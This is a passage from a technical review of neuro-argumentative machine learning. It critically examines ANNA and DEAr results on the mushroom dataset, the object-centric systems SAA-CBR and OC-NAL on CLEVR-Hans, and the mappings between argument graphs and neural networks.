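The scores are precision, recall and F1. For a single class such as "poisonous", precision is the share of mushrooms labelled poisonous that really are, and recall is the share of poisonous mushrooms that get this label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For cross-validation, Cocarascu and colleagues average each score over both classes, weighted by class size. Weighted recall equals accuracy, because each class contributes its correctly classified mushrooms divided by the total number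 of mushrooms. A classifier that labels everything "edible" would have an accuracy of 0.52 and a weighted F1 of 0.35.

### The mushroom experiments

For five-fold cross-validation, the team split the 8,124 mushrooms into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. Each run therefore trained on about 6,500 mushrooms.

ANNA was compared with two neural networks. One was a stand-alone network with a single hidden layer. The other used the autoencoder's encoder with its weights fixed, and only a classifying layer on top was trained. Both networks were trained for at most 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

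A second experiment used less training data. The team trained on 6,000 or 5,000 randomly chosen mushrooms, tested on the rest, and averaged five such runs. They dropped the stand-alone network and added decision trees, which received the same 22 features as ANNA. The table gives F1 for both experiments.

| Training mushrooms | Hidden units | ANNA | Autoencoder with classifier | Stand-alone network | Decision tree |
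|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 6,500 | 22 | 0.958 | 0.878 | 0.870 | – |
| about 6,500 | 30 | 0.962 | 0.860 | 0.880 | – |
| 6,000 | 22 | 0.976 | 0.610 | – | 0.762 |
| 6,000 | 30 | 0.966 | 0.604 | – | 0.766 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 0.954 | 0.750 | – | 0.826 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 0.970 | 0.748 | – | 0.844 |

The 2020 paper on DEAr prints the same mushroom scores with "DEAr" in place of "ANNA", so it is not an independent repetition.

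### Why the baselines look too weak

Both baselines scored lower when trained on 6,000 mushrooms than on 5,000, although more training data should not make a classifier much worse. The network's F1 was about 0.75 with 5,000 mushrooms, 0.61 with 6,000, and at least 0.86 with about 6,500 in cross-validation. Neither paper explains these changes. A single unrepresentative sample probably didn't cause the drop, because each figure for the smaller training sets averages five runs and two different kinds of classifier were affected.

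The network's other scores suggest that its training failed. With 6,000 mushrooms and 22 hidden units, its precision was 0.802 and its recall only 0.642. Precision and recall would be about equal if its mistakes were spread evenly over two classes of similar size. The gap suggests that the network gave most mushrooms the same label, at least in some runs. Its accuracy of 64% is only 12 percentage points better than labelling every mushroom "edible".

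The decision trees' scores are even stranger. In one run with 5,000 training mushrooms, trimming left only 306 distinct examples, so most test mushrooms must have had exactly the same kept features as some training mushroom. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the share of new mushrooms with an unseen combination of features is roughly the number of combinations that occur once in the sample, divided by the sample size. At most 306 combinations can occur once, so the estimate is about 6% or less.

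For the other 94%, ANNA returns the label of the matching training example, because a past case identical to the new one is the only nearest case. A decision tree does the same if it keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single label. Cocarascu and colleagues allowed leaves with just one example and mention no other limit on the trees, so ANNA and a fully grown tree should disagree on at most about 6% of the test mushrooms in that run. But with 5,000 training mushrooms, ANNA's average recall was 12.6 points higher than the trees', whichever hidden layer ANNA used. Perhaps the trees stopped growing early, or the other runs had many more distinct examples.

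The same estimate gives reason to doubt how much the argument graph contributed. A lookup table that returned the label of an identical trimmed mushroom, and otherwise answered "edible", would be right about 94% of the time from the matches alone, provided that matching mushrooms share a label. If half of the remaining mushrooms were edible, its accuracy would be about 97%. ANNA scored between 95.4% and 97.0% with this much training data. The team didn't test a lookup table, so nobody knows whether the attacks between examples improved on one.

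### A repetition with 200 mushrooms

In *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, Gould and Toni (2025) ran ANNA again, training it on only 200 mushrooms and testing it on 7,874. They used a hidden layer of 30 units and kept 22 features, as in the original experiments.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no hidden layer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradual AA-CBR | 0.98 | 0.98 |
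| ANNA | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AA-CBR without feature selection | 0.48 | 0.33 |

This reverses the 2018 ranking. A network with no hidden layer reached 0.99 from 200 mushrooms, while the 2018 network, which had a hidden layer and about 6,500 mushrooms, reached at most 0.88, so the data were evidently not too hard for a network. Gould and Toni used a learning rate of 0.02, twenty times the original, and ten times as many epochs, so the earlier network may have needed more epochs or a higher learning rate.

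ANNA's drop to 0.84 also weakens the 2018 claim that it is less sensitive than neural networks to the size of the training set. That claim was based on comparing training sets of 6,000 and 5,000 mushrooms, both large samples of this dataset. With only 200, far fewer test mushrooms can exactly match a training example. But argumentation can't fully explain the drop, because Gradual AA-CBR, which learns its features and its argument graph together, scored 0.98.

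The repetition probably used "poisonous" as the default outcome, rather than "edible" as in the original. Without feature selection, AA-CBR almost always predicts the default, and an accuracy of 0.48 and an F1 of 0.33 are what a classifier gets by labelling every mushroom "poisonous". If ANNA also used that default in the repetition, it might have scored differently with "edible".

Gould and Toni also tried ANNA on a second dataset, where the task is to grade brain tumours as low or high from 21 binary features. ANNA and AA-CBR both had an F1 of 0.67, against 0.85 for the network. The autoencoder found no subset of features that worked better than keeping all of them.

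### Rules for the mushrooms

Published rules for the mushroom data are more accurate than ANNA and much shorter. Duch offered four rules as benchmark results in a February 1997 message, reproduced in *Mushroom Database*. Each rule describes some poisonous mushrooms, and any mushroom that matches none of them counts as edible. Duch wrote that he had seen about ten papers on the dataset in the previous year, and that their rules were quite complex.

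| Rule added | Poisonous mushrooms still missed | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|
| Odour is not almond, anise or none | 120 | 98.52% |
| Spore print is green | 48 | 99.41% |
| No odour, scaly stalk below the ring, and stalk above the ring not brown | 8 | 99.90% |
| Grows among leaves and has a white cap | 0 | 100% |

In cross-validation, ANNA's recall of 0.96 corresponds to about 325 mistakes in 8,124 mushrooms, compared with 120 for the odour rule alone. *Mushroom Database* also lists STAGGER, a learning program from 1987 whose accuracy levelled off at 95% after 1,000 examples. ANNA, three decades later and with several times as many examples, did about one percentage point better.

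The comparison with Duch's rules is a little unfair to ANNA, because their accuracy refers to the whole dataset rather than to mushrooms held back for testing. However, other methods also reach 100% on held-back mushrooms. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) reports ten-fold cross-validation on all 8,124:

| Method | Test error | Size of a typical model |
|---|---|---|
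| C5.0 rules | 0.0% | 7 rules |
| C5.0 decision tree | 0.0% | 9 leaves |
| Lasso (a sparse linear model) | 0.0% | 25 coefficients |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.0% | 104 coefficients |
| CART decision tree | 1.2% | 7 leaves |
| Ridge regression | 1.7% | 113 coefficients |

For methods with adjustable settings, these are the best results, as in the ANNA paper. But the two kinds of decision tree ran with default settings. Even the less accurate one, with seven leaves and no autoencoder, made about a third as many errors as ANNA did in cross-validation. It could choose from 113 features, whereas the trees in the ANNA paper had only the 22 that the autoencoder selected.

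The same study contains a scoring system that anyone can apply by hand, also with no test errors:

- green spore print: 4 points
- grooved stalk surface above the ring: 2 points
- clustered population: 2 points
- broad gills: −2 points
- odour of almond, anise or nothing: −4 points

A mushroom is classified as poisonous if its total exceeds −3. Copies that give the threshold as 3 are missing a minus sign, since a foul-smelling mushroom with broad gills scores −2 and would then be classified as edible. Broad gills count towards "edible" here, as they do in ANNA's printed rule for example 2504.

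Automatically generated rules can be as short as Duch's. The method in *Explainable Machine Learning for Categorical and Mixed Data with Lossless Visualization* (2023) produced four rules in each fold of a ten-fold cross-validation and made no mistakes.

On the mushroom dataset, ANNA outperformed the networks and trees that Cocarascu and colleagues trained, but it doesn't outperform networks and trees in general. Accuracy on this dataset is also no reason to accept ANNA's long rules, because shorter rules are more accurate.

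The dataset is so easy partly because of how it was put together. Its 23 species have about 350 samples each on average, so a random split will almost certainly put samples of every common species in both the training and the test set. The experiments therefore don't test whether a classifier can handle a new species. Real foraging is harder, and the field guide behind the data warns that no simple rule determines whether a mushroom is edible. The "poisonous" label also includes species of unknown edibility, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository.

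### Faces and objects

The DEAr paper adds datasets on which the competing methods did better. One task was to label celebrity photographs "male" or "female", and the other was to decide whether an image showed a person, both from annotated attributes. After removing duplicates, Cocarascu and colleagues had about 110,000 face images and about 2,200 object images. They split the face images into five batches and cross-validated each separately.

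| Data | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | DEAr | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Faces | Decision tree | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces | Three nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Objects | DEAr | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Objects | Decision tree | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Objects | Three nearest neighbours | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

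The F1 scores on the faces are close. On the objects, DEAr had an accuracy of 0.94 and made about six times as many errors as each of the other two methods, although the paper calls the results comparable.

DEAr's perfect recall on the faces may come from its default argument, which leads it to label every photograph without lipstick "male". If the scores refer to the class "male", this would correctly label nearly all the men but mislabel many women, which fits a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.79. A classifier that looks only at lipstick might score about as well. Without a comparison to such a classifier, it is unclear how much the thousands of other arguments improved the scores.

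Removing duplicates also meant that no test image could have exactly the same attributes as a training image, so a lookup table would have been useless. On both datasets, DEAr did worse than the decision tree. This makes it more plausible that repeated descriptions explain ANNA's success with mushrooms, but doesn't prove it, because other things changed as well, including the default argument.

### Film and product reviews

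DEAr beat decision trees on the film and product reviews in all 14 configurations that the paper lists. Each dataset has 1,000 sentences, half positive and half negative. DEAr's best F1 score was 73.8% for films, against 72.5% for a decision tree with the same features, and 79.8% for products, against 77.0%.

The best results came from replacing containment with a different order. One sentence is more informative than another if it has more selected words and a higher total weight, where a word's weight reflects how distinctive it is for the sentence. A long positive review can then attack a short negative one even if they share no words. This differs a good deal from AA-CBR's idea of an exception.

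DEAr's lead on the films is 1.3 percentage points, slightly less than the standard error of about 1.4 points for 1,000 test sentences and an accuracy near 74%. The paper's table also suggests how much the scores vary. The only listed difference between two rows for the Amazon reviews is the order that DEAr uses. A decision tree ignores this order, yet its score changes from 75.8% to 77.0%. The paper reports no spread across folds and no significance test, so the film result is best read as a tie. The result for products, a 2.8-point lead, is somewhat stronger.

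### What the comparisons can establish

All these figures come from favourable settings. For the mushrooms, Cocarascu and colleagues published only their best combinations of settings, and they also chose the default outcome by performance. The best default was "negative" for films and "positive" for products. Both collections are evenly balanced, so neither default seems like a natural assumption to make without information. Neither paper states which data guided the choices. If the test data did, the scores are somewhat too high.

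The experiments can show that this pipeline, with its best settings, beat these baselines on these data, but not that argumentation makes predictions more accurate in general. ANNA differs from the neural networks in its features, its training and its way of predicting, and any of these could account for the difference in scores. The decision trees are a better comparison because they shared ANNA's features, but their scores on the mushroom data are the hardest to believe. A fairer test would give the same features to ANNA, a lookup table and a properly grown tree, on data where test examples rarely repeat training examples. Later systems have at least been tested on harder data. *Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) used tabular and image datasets, including the CIFAR-10 photographs.

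## Images: networks that recognise objects and arguments that classify the scene

DEAr's image experiments used attributes that people had already annotated, such as "wearing lipstick", so no network had to process the images. Two systems from 2025 start from the pixels. In both, a neural network lists the objects in an image and their properties, and arguments classify the scene from that list. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, by Gabriel de Olim Gaul, Adam Gould, Avinash Kori and Francesca Toni, describes SAA-CBR (slot attention argumentation for case-based reasoning), which turns the lists into cases for AA-CBR. *Object-Centric Neuro-Argumentative Learning*, by Jacob, Kori and colleagues (2025), describes OC-NAL, which learns rules with exceptions from the same kind of list.

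### From pixels to named objects

Both systems find the objects with slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A slot is a row of numbers that comes to describe one object. The method works as follows:

1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, produces a row of numbers for each patch of the image.
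2. The slots start with random numbers. There must be enough of them for every object and the background.
3. Each patch gets a score with each slot, and the patch's scores become shares that add up to 1.
4. Each slot takes the average of all patches, weighted by its shares, and a small network uses this average to update the slot.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

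Step 3 makes the slots compete for patches. If patch i has the score Mᵢⱼ with slot j, that slot's share of the patch is exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ). With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. One slot's share can grow only if the other's shrinks, so over the rounds the patches of one object tend to gather in one slot.

Training uses a decoder that turns each slot into a partial image and a mask showing where it belongs, then combines the partial images into one. Training reduces the difference between this combined image and the original, as in ANNA's autoencoder, and needs no labels.

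The slots are still only numbers, so small classifiers convert each one into the object's shape, colour, size and material. These classifiers do need labels. Because the slots start at random, nobody knows in advance which slot will hold which object. During training, a matching algorithm therefore pairs slots with labelled objects to minimise the total error.

### Images with a misleading cue

Both systems use CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) built it in *Right for the Right Concept* to detect classifiers that are right for the wrong reason. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes, here called A, B and C.

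| Class | Every image contains | Misleading cue in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| A | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey |
| B | a small metal cube and a small sphere | the small sphere is always metal |
| C | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none |

The validation images have the same cues, but in the test images the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be rubber. A classifier that relies on large grey cubes will therefore do well on the validation images but worse on the test images.

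This happened to the convolutional network that Stammer and colleagues trained, whose accuracy fell from 99.6% on the validation images to 70.3% on the test images. According to the technical appendix of *Right for the Right Concept* (2021), the network recognised only 12% of the test images in class A and assigned 71% of them to class B. It classified 97% of class B and all of class C correctly, so nearly all its errors came from the colour of the cube.

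CLEVR-Hans7 adds four classes, some with rules about numbers and positions, such as three spheres in the left half of the image. De Olim Gaul and colleagues leave out the class defined by a small cyan object in front of two red ones, so their modified version has six classes.

### How SAA-CBR builds its cases

The recogniser outputs every property of every object, whether or not it matters for the classes. ANNA's approach of dropping unimportant features from all examples doesn't work here, because class B requires a metal cube and the material therefore has to stay. But the material of the sphere is irrelevant and, in the training images, misleading.

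SAA-CBR therefore combines properties into what de Olim Gaul and colleagues call super-features, and selects among those. An image from class B might become {small metal cube, small sphere}. This set includes the cube's material but not the sphere's, so a small rubber sphere and a small metal sphere are treated the same. Combining properties also preserves which object each property belongs to. If the properties were listed separately, a small metal cube next to a large rubber sphere would give the same set as a large rubber cube next to a small metal sphere.

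The drawback is a long list of candidates. A super-feature can specify or leave open each of an object's properties, so three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours give 4 × 3 × 3 × 9 − 1 = 323 candidates. A feature for "one object in front of another" would need a pair of these, and there are more than 100,000 ordered pairs, so the team dropped the class with the cyan object.

SAA-CBR also reduces the number of cases. CLEVR-Hans3 has 9,000 training images, too many for an algorithm whose work can grow with the cube of the number of cases. K-means clustering groups similar descriptions, and the centre of each cluster becomes a case. Going from 9,000 cases to 900 cuts the worst-case work by a factor of a thousand. A filter then removes centres for which the recogniser was not confident enough about the objects. (The paper describes a threshold on the sum of the confidence scores.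 With at least three objects in an image, a threshold of 0.9 would remove almost nothing, so the code probably used an average.)

I would count the clustering as a real loss for the explanations, if it works as described.

A cluster centre is an average, so it may not match any actual image, and a person who asks to see the past case behind a prediction might not get one.

Sets of features cannot represent how many objects an image contains, so SAA-CBR can also use counts. One image is then an exception to another if it has at least as many of every feature and more of at least one. For example, an image with two cubes and a large cylinder can attack an image with only two cubes.

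Because AA-CBR chooses between two outcomes, classifying images into more than two classes requires a chain of graphs. For CLEVR-Hans3, the first graph separates class C from the rest, using counts and 900 cluster centres. The second separates A from B, using sets, 500 cluster centres and Supported AA-CBR's supports between cases. The six classes of the modified CLEVR-Hans7 need five graphs, and later graphs cannot correct a mistake made by an earlier one.

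### The cube, the cylinder and the sphere

De Olim Gaul and colleagues illustrate the method with a small graph whose default outcome is class A. The new image contains a large cylinder, a large cube and another cube, but no small sphere. There are four past cases:

- One has a large cylinder and belongs to another class, so it attacks the default argument.
- One has a large cylinder and a large cube and belongs to class A, so it attacks the case with only the cylinder.
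- Two contain a small sphere. The new image has none, so it attacks both.

No relevant case attacks the one with the cylinder and the cube, so the grounded extension contains it. This case defeats the only relevant objection to the default argument, so the prediction is class A. This reasoning can be presented as a dispute in which the opponent cites a past image with a large cylinder that belonged to another class, and the proponent replies that a past image with both a large cylinder and a large cube belonged to class A.

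### OC-NAL's learned rules

OC-NAL writes the recogniser's output as facts, such as "image 1 contains object 3" and "object 3 is blue". Like the method of De Angelis and colleagues, it then uses assumption-based argumentation to search for rules that cover the positive examples and none of the negative ones. For class C, Jacob and colleagues print a learned rule that amounts to this:

```
class_C(Image) ← in(Image, X), sphere(X), not exception(X)
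exception(X) ← large(X)
exception(X) ← red(X)
```

Five more exceptions rule out brown, green, cyan, blue and grey. Only yellow and purple remain of the eight colours, so the rule assigns an image to class C if it contains a small yellow or small purple sphere. The true rule requires both a small yellow sphere and a large blue sphere. A reader can work out what the rule accepts from its printed form, which is an advantage over a neural network, but this takes some effort because the rule lists what the sphere must not be.

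The rule for class A leaves out the cylinder and requires only a cube that isn't small. Many images in class B also contain a large cube, so OC-NAL often assigns them to class A.

The learner used only ten positive and ten negative examples. Its running time grew steeply with the number of examples, because it has to find a set of rules whose stable extensions fit all the examples at once. This search sometimes fails. AA-CBR has no such search, so it can handle 900 cases. With ten images of a class, a rule can easily fit every example and still miss half the definition, as the rule for class C does.

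OC-NAL did better on simpler images of flat shapes. It reached 96% to 99% on four of the six tasks, and 75% and 86% on the other two, whose rules depend on one object being above or to the left of another.

### Accuracy with and without the cue

De Olim Gaul and colleagues compared five methods. ResNet18 is a standard convolutional network. NS-CL, the neuro-symbolic concept learner of Stammer and colleagues, also uses slot attention to list objects, but it classifies the list with a neural network called a set transformer. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent.

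| Method | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | Modified CLEVR-Hans7, validation | Modified CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 98.9 | 82.4 | 96.0 | 91.3 |
| SAA-CBR | 75.6 | 75.1 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| OC-NAL | 66.9 | 68.8 | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| Slot attention with a plain classifier | 55.0 | 53.0 | 62.9 | 58.3 |
| ResNet18 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 31.0 | 29.4 |

OC-NAL's 15.8% accuracy is no better than guessing, since a random choice among six equally common classes is right 16.7% of the time. The paper's discussion presents OC-NAL's validation figures as test results.

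SAA-CBR's accuracy hardly changes when the cues disappear, while NS-CL loses 16 points on CLEVR-Hans3. NS-CL is still more accurate than SAA-CBR without the cues. De Olim Gaul and colleagues take SAA-CBR's stability as a sign that argumentation learns more general rules, but the choice of super-features could explain it just as well. If "large cube" is on the list and "large grey cube" is not, the colour cue never reaches the arguments. The paper's appendix lists the settings of each graph but not the super-features, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

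Other results contradict the paper's conclusion that purely neural methods cannot do well on these images. The paper's ResNet18 scored 31.0% on the modified CLEVR-Hans7 validation images, where the cues should have helped. The convolutional network of Stammer and colleagues scored 96.1% on the validation images of the full CLEVR-Hans7 and 84.5% on its test images. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, a December 2025 paper from the same university by Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, reported 83.5% for a ResNet18 on that test set and 60.9% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test set. Their plain classifier on top of slots scored between 85% and 89% on both. On the test images, SAA-CBR beat every baseline in its own paper except NS-CL, but with better training, the plain classifier on slots would probably have beaten SAA-CBR too.

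NS-CL may lead simply because its set transformer learned from all the training images rather than a few hundred cluster centres, an explanation De Olim Gaul and colleagues mention. They also suggest that the lead may come from end-to-end training, in which the recogniser and the classifier learn together. That seems doubtful, because they used a pre-trained recogniser for NS-CL, and in the original experiments Stammer and colleagues also trained the recogniser first, then rounded its output to definite shapes, sizes and colours before classifying.

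An experiment on CLEVR-Hans3 measured how much the additions to AA-CBR contribute to accuracy. Accuracy fell from 75.1% to 54.7% without super-features and to 68.0% without the confidence filter. Removing the supports lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, less than the variation between runs. The best settings found for the seven graphs included supports in just one, so there is still little evidence that supports improve accuracy.

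### When the recogniser is wrong

If the recogniser labels the large cube in the worked example as small, the past case with the large cylinder and the large cube becomes irrelevant, because the new image supposedly has no large cube. The objection from the case with only the cylinder then goes unanswered, so the default argument fails and the prediction changes to the other class. The dispute is still valid, but it justifies the wrong class because it relies on a false statement about the image.

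A recognition error in a new image affects one prediction, but an error in a past image can add a false case to the graph, which may affect predictions for every later image to which that case is relevant. Clustering and the confidence filter should remove some of these false cases, but not those where the recogniser is confidently wrong.

Small errors add up because a class depends on several properties. Class B requires a small metal cube and a small sphere, which makes five properties. If the recogniser got each one right 95% of the time, independently, it would get all five right only 77% of the time. Jacob and colleagues report an F1 score above 70% for the properties and blame recognition errors for some of OC-NAL's misclassifications. Stammer and colleagues tested the effect directly with NS-CL. After they corrected its reasoning with feedback based on the true class rules, it scored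 91.3% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images, and it was nearly perfect when given true object descriptions instead of the recogniser's output.

The argument-based systems make such errors easier to find. Anyone who looks at the image can see that "this image has no large cube" is false, whereas a ResNet's output contains no such statement to check. But they have to compare the dispute with the image, because nothing in the dispute itself looks wrong.

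The recogniser can only identify properties that someone has labelled. Only the division into objects works without labels, although De Olim Gaul and colleagues describe slot attention as unsupervised concept discovery. CLEVR-Hans3 has three to ten objects per image, so labelling four properties of each object in the training set takes between 108,000 and 360,000 labels, compared with 9,000 for the classes. Here, the program that draws the scenes can supply these labels automatically. People would have to label photographs, and neither system has been tried on them.

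## When a network and an argument graph compute the same function

ANNA's Theorem 5.1 equates an argument graph with a set of rules, not with a neural network. Other results do equate graphs with networks, either by constructing a network that finds a graph's accepted arguments or by treating each unit of a trained network as an argument. Either translation can be exact. However, unlike most arguments in a graph that people drew up, the units of a trained network usually don't make claims that people can discuss.

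### From arguments to networks

*Value-based Argumentation Frameworks as Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems* (d'Avila Garcez, Gabbay and Lamb, 2005) gives an algorithm that turns an argument graph into a neural network. The algorithm handles value-based graphs, in which each argument promotes a value such as life or property, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's.

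Their example is about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin by accident. He breaks into the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers. There are six arguments:

- A: Hal is justified, because he was trying to save his life.
- B: It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights.
- C: Hal compensates Carla.
- D: Hal is endangering Carla's life.
- E: Carla has plenty of insulin.
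- F: If Hal is too poor to compensate her, he should still be allowed to take it.

B and D attack A, C attacks B and D, E attacks D, and F attacks C. The network has an input, a hidden and an output layer, each with one unit per argument. An activation near 1 means that the argument is accepted, and one near −1 that it is rejected. The algorithm sets the connections as follows:

1. Each argument's input unit feeds its hidden unit, and its hidden unit feeds its output unit, both with a positive weight W.
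2. For every attack, the attacker's hidden unit feeds the target's output unit with a negative weight W′.
3. The outputs become the next inputs, and this repeats until nothing changes.

The activation function is a sigmoid rescaled to range from −1 to 1. If an argument counts as accepted when its activation is above 0.5, and W is 5, then W′ must be below −12.2 for an attack that should succeed and above −1.4 for one that should fail.

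In the chain where A attacks B and B attacks C, we can set W′ to −13 and start with all three arguments accepted. If we round activations to 1 or −1, B and C each receive 5 − 13 = −8 in the first pass, so both are rejected. In the second pass, C receives −5 from itself and +13 from the rejected B, which total 8, so C is accepted again. Further passes change nothing, and the result {A, C} is the grounded extension.

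In Hal's case, an audience that ranks property above life accepts A, C, E and F. (The paper leaves F out of this list, but nothing attacks F.) An audience that ranks life above property accepts A, B, E and F. Both audiences find Hal justified, but they disagree about the compensation.

### Too many defeated attackers

The 2005 paper claims that the algorithm is correct for every argument graph, but the proof considers only one attacker at a time. A rejected attacker has the activation −1, so it raises its target's input. Suppose a rejected argument has three attackers, one accepted and two rejected. With the weights above, it receives −5 − 13 + 13 + 13 = 8, so the network accepts it even though an accepted argument attacks it. The mushroom program would also fail in this translation. Its default argument has seven attackers, so six irrelevant poisonous examples would outweigh the one that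 applied, and the network would predict "edible".

D'Avila Garcez, Gabbay and Lamb (2013), in *A neural cognitive model of argumentation with application to legal inference*, add a bias that depends on the number of attackers. For n attackers with weight −13, a bias of −13(n − 1) works. With seven attackers, the bias is −78. If all seven are rejected, a rejected default argument receives −5 + 91 − 78 = 8 and becomes accepted. If only one is accepted, even an accepted default argument receives 5 − 13 + 78 − 78 = −8 and becomes rejected.

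However, the paper's printed ranges for the bias are too wide. With the same limit of 0.5, they allow a W of 2, an attack weight of −3 and a bias of −1.7. In the three-argument chain, C then receives about −2 + 3 − 1.7 = −0.7 after B is defeated, which is too low to reinstate C.

With a suitable bias, the network accepts an attacked argument in each pass exactly when it rejected all of that argument's attackers in the previous pass. Unattacked arguments are accepted throughout. The first pass gives final values to arguments whose attackers are all unattacked, and each later pass does the same for arguments whose attackers already have final values. In a graph without cycles, the network therefore always settles on the grounded extension.

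Results are less predictable when attacks form a cycle. If three arguments attack one another in a circle with equal weights, the 2005 network settles at 0 for all of them, which matches the empty grounded extension. But if A attacks B and C, B and C both attack D, and D attacks A, the network repeats the same ten states forever. The later paper's method stops the computation if every argument is rejected at once, and treats this as the empty extension.

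D'Avila Garcez and colleagues also suggest breaking such loops by training. They trained the looping network on one example in which A and C are both accepted, and it then settled into accepting exactly those two. Dung's theory doesn't allow this set, because A attacks C. Training had weakened the attack from −4 to −3.2 and raised C's weight for itself to 4.8. The network therefore computed a different graph from the one it came from, with a new preference for C.

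Weights can also combine in ways that Dung's theory does not allow. If an argument supports itself with weight 3 and has two attackers, each with weight −2, the attackers can defeat it together but not alone. In the 2013 paper, a hidden unit represents a deliberate joint attack and becomes active only when all the attackers are accepted.

### Learning the attacks

The translation also suggests a way to learn an unknown graph. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), Jack Mumford describes networks with a separate connection for each possible attack. The training data are people's verdicts on which arguments to accept, reject or leave undecided, and the network learns the attacks that would explain them. Mumford claims a one-to-one match between the networks and argument graphs.

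On graphs from a 2017 competition for argumentation software, the networks classified most possible attacks correctly, but many of the attacks they predicted were not in the graphs. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because different graphs can produce the same verdicts. For example, if A attacks B and B attacks C, we accept A and C and reject B, but we would do the same if A attacked B and nothing attacked C.

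In *Neural-Symbolic Probabilistic Argumentation Machines*, Riveret, Tran and d'Avila Garcez give up exact equality between the network and the argument graph. They train a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that models a probability distribution, on labels such as "accepted" and "rejected". The network learns how likely different combinations of labels are, so its answers approximate the patterns in the data.

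### The running example as four units

AA-CBR's graphs allow a simpler translation, in which the network takes the new case's features directly as input. In the running example, the four rules become four threshold units. Each unit outputs 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An input feature is 1 if the new case has it and 0 otherwise.

- Cc fires if a + c exceeds 1.5.
- Cb fires if b exceeds 0.5.
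- Ca fires if a − Cc exceeds 0.5.
- The default fires if Ca + Cb is below 0.5.

| New case | Cc | Cb | Ca | Default | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, d} | 1 < 1.5, so 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1, so 1 | 1 + 0 = 1, so 0 | + |
| {a, c} | 2 > 1.5, so 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0, so 0 | 0 + 0 = 0, so 1 | − |

Both predictions match those of the argument graph. The same construction works for every rule that ANNA extracts. The unit for an argument with m features adds up those features, subtracts the outputs of the argument's attackers, and fires if the total exceeds m − 0.5. The total reaches m only if all the features are present and no attacker has fired. Otherwise it is at most m − 1.

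For mushroom example 131, the unit would fire if the sum of its ten features, minus the output for example 2504, exceeded 9.5. The whole program would need 13 units. These units wouldn't need a correction for the number of attackers, because a rejected attacker outputs 0 and has no effect on its target.

### From networks to arguments

In *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, Potyka (2020) shows that a feed-forward network with sigmoid units is already an argument graph, provided that arguments can have degrees of strength.

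A weighted argument graph, which Potyka calls an edge-weighted QBAF, has four parts:

- a set of arguments
- a set of arrows between them
- a starting strength β(a) between 0 and 1 for every argument a
- a weight w(b, a) for every arrow from b to a, which can be any real number

An arrow with a negative weight is an attack, and one with a positive weight is a support. The starting strength expresses how strong an argument is before anyone considers its attackers and supporters. The final strengths come from repeated updates. Every argument starts at s(a) = β(a), and each update does two things:

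1. It adds up the incoming influences: α(a) = Σ w(b, a) · s(b), where the sum runs over all arguments b with an arrow to a.
2. It computes the new strength: s(a) = σ(ln(β(a) / (1 − β(a))) + α(a)).

If the strengths approach fixed values, these are the final strengths.

The logarithm in the update is the logit of the starting strength β. To make it equal a network unit's bias b, we set β = σ(b) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ). Then 1 − β = e⁻ᵇ/(1 + e⁻ᵇ), so β/(1 − β) = eᵇ, and the logarithm is b. The update becomes the formula for a sigmoid unit, s(a) = σ(b + Σ w(b′, a) · s(b′)), where the sum runs over the arguments b′ with arrows to a.

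An input argument has no incoming arrows, so its strength stays at the input value. After one update, each argument in the first hidden layer therefore has the same strength as the activation of its unit in the network. These strengths no longer change, so the next update gives the correct strengths for the next layer. After as many updates as there are layers beyond the input, every argument's final strength equals the activation of its unit. A computer can get the same result in one pass through the graph by starting at the inputs, which is how networks are normally run.

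This also means that ANNA's autoencoder, whose formulas have no biases, gives every hidden argument a starting strength of 0.5.

The threshold units of the running example fit this scheme almost exactly. If we multiply everything by 20 and replace the thresholds with sigmoids, Ca becomes σ(20a − 20Cc − 10). The feature a supports Ca, and Cc attacks it. Ca has a starting strength of σ(−10), or about 0.00005, while the default argument starts at σ(10), or about 0.99995. Ca therefore stays near zero unless its feature is present, and the default argument holds unless something attacks it.

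### A small network with numbers

An example network has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit has a bias of −1 and weights of 2 and −3 for the two inputs. The output has a bias of −0.5 and a weight of 1.5 for the hidden unit.

In the argument graph, the hidden argument starts at σ(−1) = 0.269 and the output argument at σ(−0.5) = 0.378. The first input supports the hidden argument, the second attacks it, and the hidden argument supports the output.

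| Inputs | | Hidden argument | Output argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | at the start | 0.269 | 0.378 |
| | after one update | 0.731 | 0.476 |
| | after two updates | 0.731 | 0.645 |
| (1, 1) | at the start | 0.269 | 0.378 |
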